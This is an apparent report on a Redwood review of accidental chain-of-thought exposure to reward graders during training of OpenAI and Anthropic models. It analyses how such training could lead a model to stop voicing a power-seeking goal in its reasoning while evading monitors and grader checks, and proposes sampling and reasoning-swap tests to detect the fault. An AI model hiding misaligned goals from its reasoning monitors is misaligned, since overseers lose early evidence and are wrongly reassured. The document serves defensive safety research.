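Redwood estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models after learning of the fault. The tests make a large effect unlikely, since it would probably have changed either the grader's scores or the monitorability score. A rare but very important effect is still possible. Redwood gives a probability of about 3%, with a question mark, that the training led the models to stop mentioning something concerning in their reasoning, such as a misaligned goal of seeking power.

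How convincing the disclosure is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the case very reasonable if one assumes that the missing details would support OpenAI's conclusions. The case looks somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone, because OpenAI sometimes states that something is fine without showing why. Redwood considers it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence.

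### A rare effect that both tests could miss

Redwood gives an example of how the training could have done serious harm without affecting either test. Suppose that in 0.1% of the exposed trajectories, the model's chain of thought includes a stated goal of gaining power. The grader lowers the reward for those trajectories and ignores the reasoning in all the others. The model learns not to mention the goal, and nothing else about its reasoning changes.

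The test of the grader would almost certainly miss this. Suppose two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ (Redwood's illustrative figure). They would disagree about 300 times in 10,000 comparisons. A reaction in 0.1% of trajectories would add about 10 disagreements, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 17 in either direction.

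The monitorability score would not reflect it either. Its evaluations check whether a monitor can detect particular behaviors, and the model in the example still reasons openly about what it is doing. Even if some evaluations elicited the suppressed thought, a change in one case in a thousand would hardly affect the result. If the monitor caught 79.9% of the misbehavior instead of 80%, the score would fall from 0.72 to 0.719.

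It is harder to say whether such rare feedback could change the model at all. The affected trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if the affected trajectories were of average length, they would contain about 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even this small fraction could exceed the training in most published studies of how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected figure weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI treats the actual scale as commercially sensitive.

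A grader could also react to the reasoning weakly but more often. In Redwood's example, the grader usually ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood expects that the monitorability score would probably show any dangerous damage this caused.

Redwood estimates the pressure on the reasoning by assuming that it is proportional to how much the reasoning affects the reward. If the reasoning moves the reward by only a ten-thousandth as much as the reward varies overall, then 100 million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 trajectories in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. Redwood derives this assumption from a basic form of reinforcement learning and knows of no strong evidence against it.

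That proportion may not hold under GRPO, for the same reason that a small format reward can have a large effect. When the responses in a group would otherwise tie, even a slight reaction by the grader to the reasoning determines the whole update for that group. Whether this happened at OpenAI depends on how it normalizes rewards, so this is more a reason to doubt Redwood's estimate than evidence of damage.

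OpenAI's experiments with deliberate exposure partly answer the question of scale. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to leave out a rare thought about its goals much faster than it learns to sound confident. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one in the example.

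OpenAI may also have simpler evidence. Its staff, or the models that search its training runs for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice if one in a thousand mentioned a desire for power. Staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

Even if the scenario had happened, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action, because the model would still need to reason about how to carry it out. Researchers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. If they looked for such goals in its reasoning, they would find none and might be wrongly reassured. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

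### Influences that may matter more

Redwood thinks it very plausible that two ordinary parts of training affected the reasoning of OpenAI's models more than accidental grading did. One is training new models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on an uninformative way of reasoning. The other is rewarding the response, which changes the reasoning even when the grader can't see it.

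Anthropic's documents describe both routes. Mythos Preview learned to reason partly from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models earlier in this line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so Mythos Preview could have picked up the habit even if no grader had ever read its own chain of thought. Some of the transcripts had also passed through filters that could read the reasoning.

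Scoring the response may also affect the hidden reasoning. Claude models occasionally write text resembling their reasoning in the part that users see, and graders score that part. If a model learns to keep such text pleasant in its responses, it may do the same in its hidden reasoning.

In an appendix to Redwood's review of the Anthropic incidents, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimized the reasoning, mainly through this second route rather than the accidents. Greenblatt also expects such pressure to affect mostly thoughts that a model doesn't need to write down.

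Redwood therefore argues that activists and company staff would be wrong to focus too much on preventing training on the chain of thought, since even hiding it perfectly from graders might not keep models monitorable. But accidental exposure is the easiest of these problems to fix, because fixing it doesn't require giving up anything useful. Redwood worries more about the faulty process than about the damage to these particular models. A similar mistake could lead a developer to train on its own safety tests and then trust the results. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report and probably takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that it does rely on.

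### Reading what the grader receives

Redwood suggests two ways to find such faults. The simpler one is to read a random sample of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. Reading stored transcripts is not enough, because they may keep the reasoning and the response in separate fields even if the grading code later joins them.

If a share p of the episodes is exposed and someone reads n random samples, the probability of missing the fault is

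$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

For Mythos Preview, p is about 0.08, so the probability that 100 samples miss the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, p is at most 0.0001, so 100 samples would find it at most about 1% of the time. The table applies the formula to each disclosed share and to Anthropic's target.

| Case | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples for a 95% chance |
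|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (lower bound) | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's target | 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error (upper bound) | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A reader who knew that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be in the grader's input would almost certainly have found the largest fault in an afternoon. The smaller faults call for an automatic search. A program could easily check 30,000 samples by looking for each episode's chain of thought in the grader's input.

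Sampling at random across all episodes is also inefficient, because these faults cluster. The 8% error affected three kinds of task, and presumably came from the code for particular training environments. If an environment exposes the reasoning in every episode, one sample from it is enough to find the fault, however small its share of the total. But one sample per environment could have missed the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected only requests for long reports on certain topics. Redwood also suggests checking the most influential parts of training, such as the end, especially carefully.

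Checks for leaked reasoning need to sample malformed outputs separately. If a parser hides the reasoning only when it finds a closing think tag, the grader will see the full text of any output that lacks the tag, and a sample of well-formed outputs won't reveal the leak.

A fault is harder to catch before the first large training run, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. Even so, finding the fault after training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 might have kept it out of Mythos Preview's training.

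### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood's other check tests whether the reasoning affects the reward. The developer replaces only the chain of thought in a finished trajectory and runs the grader again. If the grader is a fixed rule and the mask works, the reward will be the same. Any difference means that the reasoning is affecting the reward. This check can run automatically on many trajectories, and it also covers reward code that receives the reasoning in a form that is hard to inspect by eye.

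Some parts of the reward are supposed to change with the chain of thought. A length penalty that counts all tokens changes when the chain of thought gets longer, and a format reward changes when a tag is missing. The replacement chain of thought should therefore have the same length and tags as the original, or the developer should turn off those parts of the reward during the test.

Language-model graders add noise because they may give different scores to identical text. Suppose repeated scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reasoning changes the average score by 0.1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a developer needs about 800 pairs of scores for the average change to be twice its standard error. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the grader's inputs instead of its scores. If replacing the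 chain of thought changes even one character of the input, the mask has failed.

Comparing inputs shows only that the reasoning was exposed. To find out whether the exposure mattered, the developer has to compare scores. Swapping one ordinary chain of thought for another would probably miss a grader that reacts to one trajectory in a thousand. Instead, the developer can write the incriminating sentence itself, insert it into a few hundred chains of thought and see whether the scores fall. In Redwood's example, the grader would lower the reward almost every time, so this test would make obvious an effect too rare for either of OpenAI's tests to detect. However, the developer has to guess which thoughts the grader might punish.

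Redwood guesses that someone could have found the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process for catching most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. It calls this wild speculation about how Anthropic works. It also guesses that the fault arose because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could have exposed the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for checking them all.
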